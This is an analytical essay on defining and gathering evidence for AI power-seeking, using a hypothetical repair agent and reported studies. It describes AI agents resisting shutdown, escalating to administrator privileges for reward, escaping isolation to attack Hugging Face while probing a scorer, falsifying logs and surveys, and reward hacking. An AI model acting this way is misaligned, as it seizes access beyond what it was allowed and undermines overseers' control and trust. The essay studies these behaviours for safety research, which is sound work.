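Turner and Butlin can both be right, because they are answering different questions. Butlin's goals are standards set by a history of learning, whereas Turner is concerned with what the trained agent would choose. Butlin says his account does not describe having a goal in mind, or what makes an animal's behaviour goal-directed rather than habitual. It is also not an account of intention, which Ward and colleagues (2024) define separately in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. The repair agent could have reward as its goal in Butlin's sense and still ignore its score and fix the machine, even if it could edit that score.

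In a note added in 2023, Turner says the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn a policy directly from reward without learning a model of the environment. That covers the repair agent as described, but not R-Max, which calculates how much reward each sequence of actions should bring. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A comment under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* gives the example of a form of tree search that compares possible futures and directly maximises reward.

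Language models also complicate Turner's argument because they have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In his follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner says that he had not fully appreciated this in 2022 and now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely, though he still thinks the evidence is mostly against it. When models write the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem, he says they are finding unintended ways to pass the test, not pursuing the reward signal. He also cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

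By the same reasoning, an agent can come to pursue power. Suppose that before taking action A, the repair agent sometimes thought that it should get wider permissions because they are usually useful. The reward for the fixes that followed would have strengthened that thought along with A, even though the reward never measured permissions. If the agent had instead taken A automatically in response to the fault report, there would have been no such thought to strengthen. The rewards and the rate of taking A could be identical in both cases, so knowing A's function isn't enough to tell whether the agent pursues power.

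### An objective inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what training optimises it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A system is an optimiser, in the paper's sense, if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap does no searching, although its designer searched for something that would keep water in a bottle. Plants mostly follow heuristics that evolution selected. Humans also search for ways to get what they want, and what they want often differs from what evolution selected for, as when people decide not to have children.

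A learned objective can likewise differ from the one used in training. In an example much like CoinRun, every door in the training mazes is red. An agent rewarded for reaching doors might instead learn the objective of reaching red things. After training, the agent's actions depend on the objective it learned, not directly on the one that determined its rewards.

This definition and Butlin's can classify the same system in opposite ways. A repair agent that takes A without any search has a goal for Butlin but only a purpose for Hubinger and colleagues. A planner that uses its programmers' model to search for the best plan is an optimizer for Hubinger and colleagues but not an agent for Butlin. For Hubinger and colleagues, the repair agent would have power as its final goal only if it searched for plans and scored them by how much power they brought. If it scored plans by whether they led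 to a fix, it could still pursue power as a means to that fix.

The definition is clear about what kind of fact matters, but it is hard to apply. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described optimization as notoriously difficult to define. The word "explicitly" is a particular problem, because it isn't obvious what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, and humans are supposed to be a clear example of systems with goals. The definition also covers gradient descent, which improves a network's weights by small local steps but is very different from the planning that makes people worry about powerful AI. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

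One way around the problem is to ask what the system can do rather than how it stores its objective. For example, we can ask whether it considers different plans, chooses between them by their outcomes, and revises a plan when circumstances change. Each of these abilities is a matter of degree. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a simpler requirement, that an agent must be able to model the counterfactual outcomes of its actions. To meet this requirement, the repair agent would have to be able to model what would happen if it used only ordinary access.

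Researchers have started to look for such states directly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids towards a goal square. They used probes, small networks trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered the goal's approximate position, and the best of them identified the model's next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map decoded from the model's activity, so many of its mistakes may reflect an imprecise picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

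The probes give good evidence only that the model's internal states stand for something, but an explicit representation must also help to choose actions. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to match a grid in which the goal or the agent had moved, its choices changed only if they altered all layers at once. They regard the causal link between these states and the model's behaviour as still unproven.

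### The devaluation test

Psychologists who study animal learning test whether an action depends on its expected outcome. In a typical test, a rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive away from the lever, for example by following them with a drug that causes nausea. A rat that presses to get pellets should then press less, while one that presses out of habit carries on. The lever delivers no pellets during the test, because otherwise the rat could learn that pressing now has a bad result. Long training often turns goal-directed pressing into a habit.

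The agent in the Q-learning example can have a goal in Butlin's sense and still fail this test. After three attempts, its estimate for requesting access is 0.45. Suppose it then learns, from separate practice on machines where it already has access, that using the access no longer leads to a repair. Its estimate for repairing falls, but its estimate for requesting access stays at 0.45 until it makes the request again, so it still prefers the request to the standard reply. R-Max would recalculate the value of the request as soon as its model of the environment changed.

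To test the trained repair agent, the company could freeze its weights and change the maintenance notes it reads before choosing. In one condition, the notes show that administrator access now gives no more options than ordinary access. In another, they show that an engineer has already fixed the fault, but administrator access still gives the same extra options as before. The company counts only the agent's first choice, made before it can see any results.

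| What explains A | Access gives no extra options | The fault is already fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A habit triggered by fault reports | Still takes A | Still takes A |
| A goal of fixing faults | Has no reason to prefer A | Has no reason to take A |
| A goal of gaining power | Has no reason to prefer A | Still takes A |

An agent in the middle row takes A because of what access makes possible, so it may still pursue power as a means. The table also doesn't separate a goal of fixing faults from a goal of scoring well. To tell them apart, the company could use the choice in Turner's definition, letting the agent choose between making a repair that earns no score and getting a score without making a repair.

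A can have the same selected function whichever row fits the agent, because the test shows what A depends on now, not what made A successful in training.

The notes must only supply information, because an agent that stops taking A when the notes forbid it may just be obedient. An agent that keeps taking A may have misunderstood the notes, so the company should check separately whether the agent can predict what administrator access will do. Psychologists make a similar check when they offer the rat free pellets to see whether it now refuses them. A change in behaviour is weaker evidence if training included similar notes, since the agent may have learned one habit for machines with useful access and another for machines without it.

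One experiment by Arghal and colleagues comes close to the first condition, although they did not first train the model to collect useful keys and then make the keys useless. In some of their grids, the model had to pick up a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always did. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. On grids with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key lying on one of them in 67.3% of runs. They suggest that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override this association. If so, the model's tendency to pick up keys is more like a habit than a goal, and it may have come from copying text about keys rather than from being rewarded for using them.

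## Gathering evidence about a model's training history

Tests on the trained repair agent can show what its access-taking (action A) depends on now. The claim that training reinforced A because A gained power is about the past, and its three parts need separate evidence. A must have become more common during training. Reward must have followed A more often than it followed ordinary access (action B) in the same situations. That difference must have come from the wider options A gave the agent, not from some other effect of A.

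### What behaviour alone can show

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against "emergence misattribution", the mistake of concluding from deceptive behaviour in a new setting that the model came up with the strategy itself. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. A model can likewise take a strategy from its prompt or training data. The same warning applies to power-seeking, but the selected-effects theory needs a finer distinction than Shkolnikov's, between strategies the model copied from training text and strategies it learned through reward.

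*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a test of power-seeking in finished models, illustrates the problem. It put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux machine, much like the repair agent's, and gave them sequences of ten tasks, such as creating a user account with limited rights. The models could do every task without extra power, and the researchers counted it as power-seeking when a model acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. They also varied whether the prompt threatened to terminate the model for a low pass rate and whether it warned that someone would look for shortcuts.

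Across 2,800 tasks, a judge model flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers upheld 40 of them. After this review, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases looked more like confusion about which task it had been given. The judge could detect blatant cases, since it flagged all 40 runs in which the prompt told a model to acquire privileges and persist despite termination signals.

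Low rates like these don't rule out past selection for power. Azarm and colleagues tuned their judges not to flag unneeded administrator commands where using them is standard practice, so the judges might not have flagged the repair agent's habit. Later training may also have suppressed a habit that reward had reinforced. High rates wouldn't have established selection either, because a model can learn from the logs of human administrators to give itself administrator rights.

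Models sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, but in 1.0% of tasks that took five turns or fewer. We would expect this difference if training had rewarded models for seeking more access when the ordinary approach failed. But longer attempts also contain more actions for the judge to flag, so the difference could appear even if training had never rewarded such actions.

Experiments on shutdown leave the same gap. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between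 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

Reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems may have rewarded these models for getting round obstacles, and they may treat the shutdown script as another obstacle. A follow-up study by DeepMind researchers fits this hypothesis. The researchers told three models that they could comply by continuing to request problems, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model whose main goal was to survive should have resisted more after being given that explanation.

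Thorstad concludes that the experiments are weak evidence of resistance when both the request and its reasons are clear. They are even weaker evidence about the models' training history, since the models may have been unsure which instruction took priority. Testing the hypothesis would require finding out how often getting around an obstacle earned reward in training, and whether earlier versions of the models resisted less.

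Comparing two modes of one finished model doesn't reveal its training history either. Huang and colleagues found more signs of misaligned motives in Qwen models when the models reasoned before answering. This suggests that reasoning affects the behaviour, but it can't identify which stage of training made the models reason that way.

### Reading the reward records

The most direct evidence is a record of each training episode, including the situation, the action, the permissions the agent gained, what it did with them and the reward. To use these records, a developer has to compare actions taken in similar situations. Suppose the repair agent meets 500 easy faults, which it fixes 90% of the time with or without administrator access, and 500 hard ones, which it fixes 50% of the time either way. It happens to gain access for 80% of the easy faults and 20% of the hard ones. It then fixes 82%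 of the faults for which it has access and only 58% of the others, although access made no difference.

Training would not favour A on average here, because A has no advantage within either group. The gap of 24 percentage points comes entirely from when the agent used A. A developer who compares A with B separately for easy and hard faults will find no gap, but can make this comparison only if the records include how hard each fault was.

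Reading training records costs much less than training a model, if the developer kept them, but outsiders rarely see them. A large training run also produces far more episodes than people can read, so developers use other models to sort them, which introduces errors.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, agents it had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident led to two reports in August, which cover different parts of the history.

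METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' conduct during the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions more, but in both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score.

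This finding about motive does not show which training produced the behaviour. Training may have rewarded earlier agents for investigating scorers or for persistence in general. The agents may also have worked out during the test that understanding the scorer would help. METR could not distinguish these possibilities because its investigation did not cover incidents from training.

OpenAI did examine the training. In one episode, an agent had to publish a post with a specified update time on a local website, but the interface gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser had administrator privileges. It used them to give itself wider access, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs for the main model in the incident.

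The episode closely resembles the repair agent's use of A, since the reward measured only the task. Together with the rise in probing, it is good evidence that training reinforced the behaviour and that gaining access was sometimes a step towards reward.

It is not yet evidence of selection for power in general. The agent needed only the ability to change one timestamp, although it gained much more, so its success didn't depend on having a wide range of options. Probing might also have become more frequent because the model became more persistent or better at finding weaknesses. To rule this out, OpenAI could compare the reward for probing with the reward for staying within the intended limits on the same tasks.

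The circumstances of the test also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board. This helps explain when the agents looked for another route, but not why training had left them so ready to look for one.

OpenAI believes that unauthorised communication between agents first arose because the models had learned to cooperate through an official tool and continued to do so in settings without it. Training then reinforced this communication. During one training run its overall rate stayed fairly flat, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. If OpenAI is right, the first cases were a by-product of another skill, and only the later ones can have a selected function of their own.

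METR has since called for fuller investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks, among other things, whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs that reinforced it. Such an investigation could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the developer's systems.

### Comparing checkpoints

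A developer who saves checkpoints can run the same tests on each one to find out when a behaviour became common. If the repair agent takes A 10% of the time before reinforcement learning and almost always afterwards, copying administrators' logs can't explain the rise. The tests cost far less than training the model, and anyone can run them if the developer has released the checkpoints. For most commercial models, though, only the developer has the checkpoints.

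In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) made such a comparison with OLMo-3-7B-Think, which has public checkpoints. They used a 76-task benchmark from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The tasks test whether a model reasons about strategies such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

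OLMo-3 was trained first on example answers and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
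| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The first 200 steps of reinforcement learning added only six answers, and a second judge agreed with the first on 55% of the answers at that point. The peak is therefore weak evidence that reward strengthened instrumental reasoning. The final decline is better supported, since the judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% at the end.

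Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewarding correct answers to maths and coding problems gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself. The decline therefore can't be generalised to an agent like the repair agent, which gets more done with more access. The model may also have stopped expressing such reasoning without losing the tendency behind it.

The way researchers get answers from a model can also distort the comparison. Shkolnikov notes that random sampling can produce an answer that the model scores lower than an alternative. Alparslan and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most probable next token, but with that method a small shift in probability, such as from 49% to 51%, can reverse an answer. The company can avoid both problems for the repair agent by recording the probability of A at each checkpoint.

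*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) compares checkpoints from part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. It reports that the model increasingly reasoned about how its tasks were graded and who might be watching. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model mentioned that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training contained no alignment tasks.

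In one test concerning power, the model filled in a private survey that would decide which abilities it received in a later deployment. It then had to give a copy to a safety board that would deny the upgrades if the answers were too power-seeking. The test measured whether the model falsified the copy. The model reasoned more about reward and oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions started high and showed no significant net change. Testing only the final checkpoint would have shown the high rate and wrongly suggested that this stretch of training had caused it.

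Testing only the finished model can also miss behavior that rose or was common earlier in training. In another test, a model under pressure to falsify a log did so 95.2% of the time late in this stage of reinforcement learning, but 0.7% of the time in the version OpenAI deployed. Reasoning about grading and oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model came to act well for good reasons or merely stopped putting this reasoning into words.

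OpenAI found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning in the same o3 checkpoints on some of the tests from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The paper studies how reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend, can lead to misbehaviour in other settings. However, successful reward hacking was very rare in this part of o3's training, so the result is only weak evidence about whether reward hacking has this effect. If it does, a model might begin to seek power even though gaining power had never helped it earn reward. On the selected-effects theory, that power-seeking would be a by-product of selection for reward hacking.

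### Retraining without the suspected advantage

Comparing checkpoints can show that A became more common during reinforcement learning, but not why. To find the cause, the company can train two sets of agents from the checkpoint saved before reinforcement learning. One set trains as before. For the other, administrator access still produces the same credential and log entry but no longer helps with repairs. If A spread because access helped with repairs, it should become common only in the first set.

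The company has to remove the advantage of access without penalising A. If it withheld the reward whenever the agent took A, A would earn nothing while B still earned 0.5 on average, so A would decline no matter what had made it successful before.

Making access useless also makes the task harder, which could affect what the agents learn. The company can check for this by training a third set of agents with the protected files open to everyone, so that A and B both fix 90% of faults. If A does not rise in either the second or the third set, task difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

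Another reason to train several agents in each set is that the sets could differ by chance. If removing the advantage had no effect, then with three agents in each set, all three from the original set would still take A more often than all three from the other set about one time in 20. With five in each set, this would happen about one time in 252.

The company should compare how fast A rises in each set, not just the final rates, because even the log entry's small advantage could eventually make A almost universal. Retraining also shows only what happens in new runs, which may differ from the original. A small change to the training mix can produce a different habit, as it did when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels.

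This experiment is affordable for a small agent, but each additional run may be very expensive for a large model, so a developer might retrain a smaller model or repeat only the period in which the behaviour became more common. Outsiders can't do either without the early checkpoint, the training tasks, the grader and enough computing power. Still, retraining gives stronger evidence about causes than the other methods because it changes only the suspected cause.

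### Attributing behaviour to training data

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. Let θ be the trained weights, L(x, θ) the model's loss on a training example x, and f(θ) the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of A. If x receives a small extra weight ε in the average training loss, f changes at the rate:

df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

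The first term describes how the behaviour changes with each weight, and the last describes how the loss on this example changes. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how quickly that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Removing one of n examples corresponds to setting ε to −1/n.

Suppose the repair agent first learns by copying 1,000 administrators' logs, 100 of which show A, and its only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of choosing A. It learns to choose A 10% of the time. Both ∇f and H are then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and ∇L for a log that shows A is −0.9, so df/dε is 0.9. Removing one such log should lower the probability by 0.9/1,000, from 10% to 9.91%. Retraining without that log gives 99/999, which is also 9.91%.

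The estimate is much worse for large changes. If the company removes 800 of the 900 logs that show B, the formula predicts that the probability of A will rise to 18%. But half of the 200 remaining logs show A, so the true figure is 50%.

For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss where H can be inverted, but large models usually finish training without reaching one.

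In reinforcement learning, the training data also depend on the agent. If the company removed an early success with A, the agent would take A less often afterwards and produce different episodes. The formula holds those later episodes fixed. A developer can instead save the updates during training and add up how much each episode changed the probability of A at the time, but this too leaves out an episode's effect on what the agent tried later.

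Neither method shows which property of an episode mattered. In its first 1,000 episodes, the repair agent fixes about 90 faults after taking A. If extra access never makes a repair harder, the agent would have fixed about 50 of those faults with ordinary access too. An episode in which the extra access made no difference strengthens A just as much as one in which it was essential, because the update depends only on the action and the reward. A's advantage appears only when the developer compares these episodes with similar ones in which the agent took B. A developer can use a list of the most influential episodes to decide where to look, but can't use it to separate selection for access from selection of whatever came with it.

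The developer can do this kind of attribution, and so can outsiders who have both the weights and the training data. It usually takes more compute than testing checkpoints but much less than repeated retraining. Models with a known history would be useful for checking the results. Shkolnikov mentions AuditBench, for which researchers trained models on synthetic examples to give them hidden behaviours. If a method can't trace those behaviours to those examples, it shouldn't be trusted on a model whose history is unknown.

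### Grading the evidence

Each grade below also requires the evidence for the grades above it. The grades are inferred from the selected-effects theory, not taken from a published scale.

| Grade | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Compatible with selection | The trained system gains power, and its training could have rewarded this |
| Rise during training | The behaviour became more common during reinforcement learning |
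| Selection of the behaviour shown | The behaviour earned more reward than the alternatives in the same situations |
| Selection for access shown | The behaviour rises less, or not at all, when access no longer helps to earn reward |
| Selection for power shown | The advantage depends on having a wide range of options, not on one credential or file |

The results from *SysAdmin* and the shutdown experiments, and METR's finding about motive, are at most compatible with selection. The early rise in OLMo-3 barely reaches the second grade of evidence because the judges often disagreed. OpenAI's study of o3 reaches that grade for reasoning about reward and oversight, but not for misaligned actions on the power-seeking survey.

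OpenAI's review of the training behind the Hugging Face incident provides the strongest evidence here. It documents both a rise in probing and episodes in which extra access led to reward, so it falls between the second and third grades. In tasks that were impossible by the intended route, probing was clearly more likely to earn reward. For the other tasks, probing and the intended route still have to be compared.

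The case for selection for power would be weaker if the behaviour had been just as common before reinforcement learning, had earned no more reward than its alternatives, or rose just as quickly after retraining with useless access. To strengthen the evidence for its own finding, OpenAI could repeat part of the training run with the extra privileges present but useless. It could then offer agents a narrow permission for each task and check whether they still chose full administrator access and whether that choice still earned more reward.

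## Comparing the verdict with causal and motivational definitions

Proof that training selected a behaviour because it gained power would show that the behaviour is power-seeking only on the etiological definition. The causal definition depends only on the behaviour's effects, and the motivational definition only on what motivates the system. Thorstad observes that few versions of the argument for AI catastrophe discuss power at length, and he wants future research to say precisely what it means for artificial agents to be power-seeking. Applying the three definitions to the same cases is one way to start.

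### Six cases

The repair agent has a reinforced habit of taking administrator access (action A) whenever a fault report arrives, and it does so without any goal of having power. Suppose experiments have also shown that training strengthened A because A gave the agent a wide range of options. The company then moves the agent to locked-down machines, where administrators have no more permissions than anyone else. The agent still performs A, although it now gains nothing by doing so.

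The new plan comes from a different repair agent, one that does make plans. Some months after its training ended, it reads that the company's on-call manager can approve changes on every machine. Nothing in its training involved managers or on-call rotas. It works out that this authority would let it do more, and adds its name to the rota.

A random-number generator might also, by coincidence, produce the same weights as the habit-driven agent's. Or the company might record that agent's commands and train a second network to imitate them. The chance duplicate and the imitator both take A. In the remaining case, the installer bug left the agent with access it never used.

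| Case | Causal definition | Motivational definition | Etiological definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installer bug | Yes: the agent ends up with more power | No: no goal of having power moved it | No: unused access earned no reward |
| Reinforced habit | Yes: A widens the agent's options | No: the fault report triggers A | Yes: earlier gains in power strengthened A |
| Same habit on locked-down machines | No: A gives no extra options | No: the fault report triggers A | Yes: A has the same history |
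| New plan | Yes: the agent gains authority over every machine | Yes: the agent acts to get that authority | No: the plan has no earlier instances |
| Chance duplicate | Yes: A widens its options | No: it works exactly like the original | No: it has no history of selection |
| Imitator | Yes: A widens its options | No, unless it acquired a goal while learning to imitate | Unclear: its training rewarded matching the recordings, not gaining power |

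Whether a case counts under one definition doesn't determine whether it counts under another. The etiological definition isn't simply looser than the motivational one, because the new plan counts under the motivational definition but not the etiological one. It also isn't simply stricter than the causal definition, because the habit on locked-down machines counts under the etiological definition but not the causal one. If we add an ordinary repair, a new plan that fails, and a trained, goal-driven attempt to gain power that either succeeds or fails, the cases cover all eight combinations of yes and no under the three definitions.

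A defender of the causal definition could reduce the disagreement about failures by counting actions that raise the agent's *expected* power. An attempt at A while the permissions server is down would then count, because the server usually works. The habit on locked-down machines still wouldn't, since A never gives the agent anything there. It may seem odd to call that habit power-seeking at all, because the agent doesn't believe that it might gain permissions, whereas someone who digs for gold where there is none believes that there might be some.

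The reinforced habit on ordinary machines is the case that most strongly supports the etiological definition. The causal definition groups the habit with the installer bug, although changing what earns reward would weaken the habit and have no effect on the bug. Under the motivational definition, the habit counts as the same kind of thing as an ordinary repair, even though the agent keeps ending up with control of the machine.

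This case also supplies a step missing from the usual argument about power. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A reinforced habit doesn't require any such weighing. Access helped the agent earn reward, so training strengthened A. The agent's other values can't restrain it if it doesn't consult them, and only other rewards or penalties in training could have stopped the habit from forming.

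The choice of definition also affects what counts as an example of power-seeking. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which quotes Carlsmith's definition, judged the empirical evidence of power-seeking weak and found no convincing real-world cases at that time. OpenAI has since described the training episode in which an agent used its browser's administrator privileges to change a timestamp. This episode counts as power-seeking under the causal definition. It would also count under the etiological definition if earlier gains of this kind had strengthened the behaviour. Counting it under the motivational definition would require evidence of what motivated the agent.

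### A new plan from an old capacity

The new plan is the hardest case for the etiological definition because it is the kind of power-seeking that worries people most. Carlsmith considers the objection that humans seek power because evolution often selected for it directly, and that AI systems won't share this history. He replies that some versions ignore the main argument, that power would be useful to planners with many different objectives. He takes a stronger version more seriously. Evolution didn't select for creatures that don't seek power, so developers who try to build such systems might find it fairly easy. But if he is right about planners, a system could start to seek power without any history of selection for it, and the etiological definition would not cover this case.

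A defender can reply that the plan is new but the capacity that produced it is not. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) describes two ways a thing can have a function. It can be a copy of earlier things whose effects help explain why the copy exists. It can also have a derived function, if it is the product of something that has a function and normally performs it by making such products.

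Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, uses Millikan's example of a chameleon, on the assumption that its colour changes are for camouflage. A mechanism in the skin has the function of matching the skin's colour to whatever the animal sits on. On a leaf of a shade no chameleon has met before, the mechanism produces a colour no ancestor had, but that colour still has the function of hiding the animal. Garson finds it inelegant to add a separate kind of function, the derived function, for such cases. Roloff answers that derived functions only redescribe ordinary ones, because when the background is this leaf, matching it *is* turning this shade of green.

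On Roloff's definition, a new item has an effect as its derived function if three conditions hold:

- The producer of the item already has that effect as a function.
- The producer achieves the effect by first making items of this kind.
- The producer made this item in roughly the way that normally explains its success.

Neither Millikan nor Roloff discusses power-seeking, but the conditions are easy to apply to the rota. Suppose training strengthened the agent's planning because its plans led to fixes. If the agent then joins the rota to repair a machine, the plan inherits the function of fixing faults. Whether it also inherits the function of gaining power depends on how earlier plans succeeded. If they often succeeded by obtaining what the task required, such as credentials, a budget or an engineer's help, gaining power may already be one of the planner's functions, and joining the rota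 is a new way of performing it. If successful plans only involved choosing the right file, the planner has no such function to pass on.

The defender could describe the planner's function more broadly, as bringing about whatever a fix requires. Roloff thinks the mechanisms that form people's concepts are flexible enough to give functions to concepts of almost anything, including democracy and microwave ovens. Any step in a repair plan could also get a function in this way, including adding a name to a rota. But someone would have to read the plan to find out that the agent joined the rota for the manager's authority. The main attraction of the etiological definition was that it could do without this kind of evidence, which the motivational definition requires.

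Derived functions don't cover the most alarming plans. Suppose the agent wants the manager's authority for its own sake, or to stop the company from retraining it. A plan to get authority for either reason doesn't contribute to a fix. Unless training also rewarded such plans, gaining power for these ends is not a function of the planner, and the agent is no longer planning in the way that made earlier plans succeed. A plan can inherit a function only to the extent that it continues what training rewarded, and much of the worry about capable planners is that their plans might not do this.

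### Swampman and present risk

The chance duplicate is a version of Swampman, from a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence an exact copy of Davidson forms there. Swampman behaves just as Davidson would, but he has no history of evolution or learning.

Philosophers mostly use the Swampman case against theories of what thoughts are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys theories on which this depends at least partly on functions. If functions come from history, Swampman's thoughts seem to be about nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which colleagues considered this problem the most important obstacle to accepting such a theory. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Millikan, Neander and Dretske among its targets.

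Millikan accepts the result for functions. If a duplicate of you appeared by accident, she says, its heart would not have the function of circulating blood, and its scratching would not be for anything. It would resemble a thing with functions as fool's gold resembles gold. She adds that nothing so complex has ever come about without the right sort of history. Present traits are therefore a reliable sign of functions, but they are not what gives a thing its functions.

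No company will ever meet a chance duplicate either, because a billion weights of 16 bits each can take 2 to the power of 16 billion combinations, a number about 4.8 billion digits long. Imitators are common, however, because developers often train one model on another's outputs. Behaviour is therefore a less reliable sign of history in AI systems than in animals. Two agents may take A equally often even though only one of them ever earned reward by having access.

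Millikan's definition might still cover the imitator. The original agent takes A because access led to fixes, the recordings contain A because the original agent takes it, and the imitator takes A because the recordings contain it. The imitator's behaviour is arguably a copy that exists because of what earlier instances achieved, so it could have the function of gaining access. Butlin holds that an agent must itself have learned from consequences, and so denies that such an imitator is an agent at all. Someone who adopts the etiological definition has to decide whether copying preserves functions. If it does, a model trained only on administrators' logs may already have behaviour with the function of gaining power, since administrators type the logged commands partly because they work. If it doesn't, a developer can remove a function without changing what the system does, by training an imitator.

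The duplicate raises a more practical objection when the subject is power rather than thought. The original agent and its duplicate will take administrator access on the same machines, and the company has the same reason to stop both. The risk depends on what a system will do, whatever its past. In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter defend a forward-looking theory that fits this concern better, in which a structure's function concerns effects it is apt to have later, even if the occasion never arises. Such a theory could give the duplicate's A a function as soon as someone ran the file, though it wouldn't explain how A came to be there.

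A defender of the etiological definition can reply that nobody knows exactly what a system will do, and that its history is evidence of what it will do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is about to use the trained agent on a new kind of machine. If the agent's habit of taking A carries over, it will take A in 90% of attempts, and otherwise in 5%. Without training records, the company would give the habit a 50% chance of carrying over. The records show that A earned reward on many kinds of machine, so the company raises this chance to 80%.

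The company then tests the new machines. After one test in which the agent doesn't take A, the 80% falls to about 30%. After three such tests it falls to about 0.5%, compared with about 0.1% if the company had started from 50%. The records made a large difference before the tests but very little afterwards. History is therefore most useful where testing is difficult, for example because the situation is too dangerous to stage or because the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

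Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use training as evidence that narrows down what an agent now pursues, not as something that gives its actions a function. They expect the agent to have learned one of the goals compatible with its training. They then argue that, under certain assumptions, incentives to seek power are still likely to hold, and that this helps predict what the agent will do in new situations.

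The reply no longer applies if the company can calculate from the weights what the agent would do on any machine, because the history would then add nothing to the forecast. This holds even if training continues, because each update depends on the current weights, the state of the training process and the new rewards. Under the same training, the duplicate would keep or lose its habit just as the original would. History can explain where a habit came from and justify looking for it elsewhere, but it can't make one of two identical systems more dangerous than the other.

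### Intention without history

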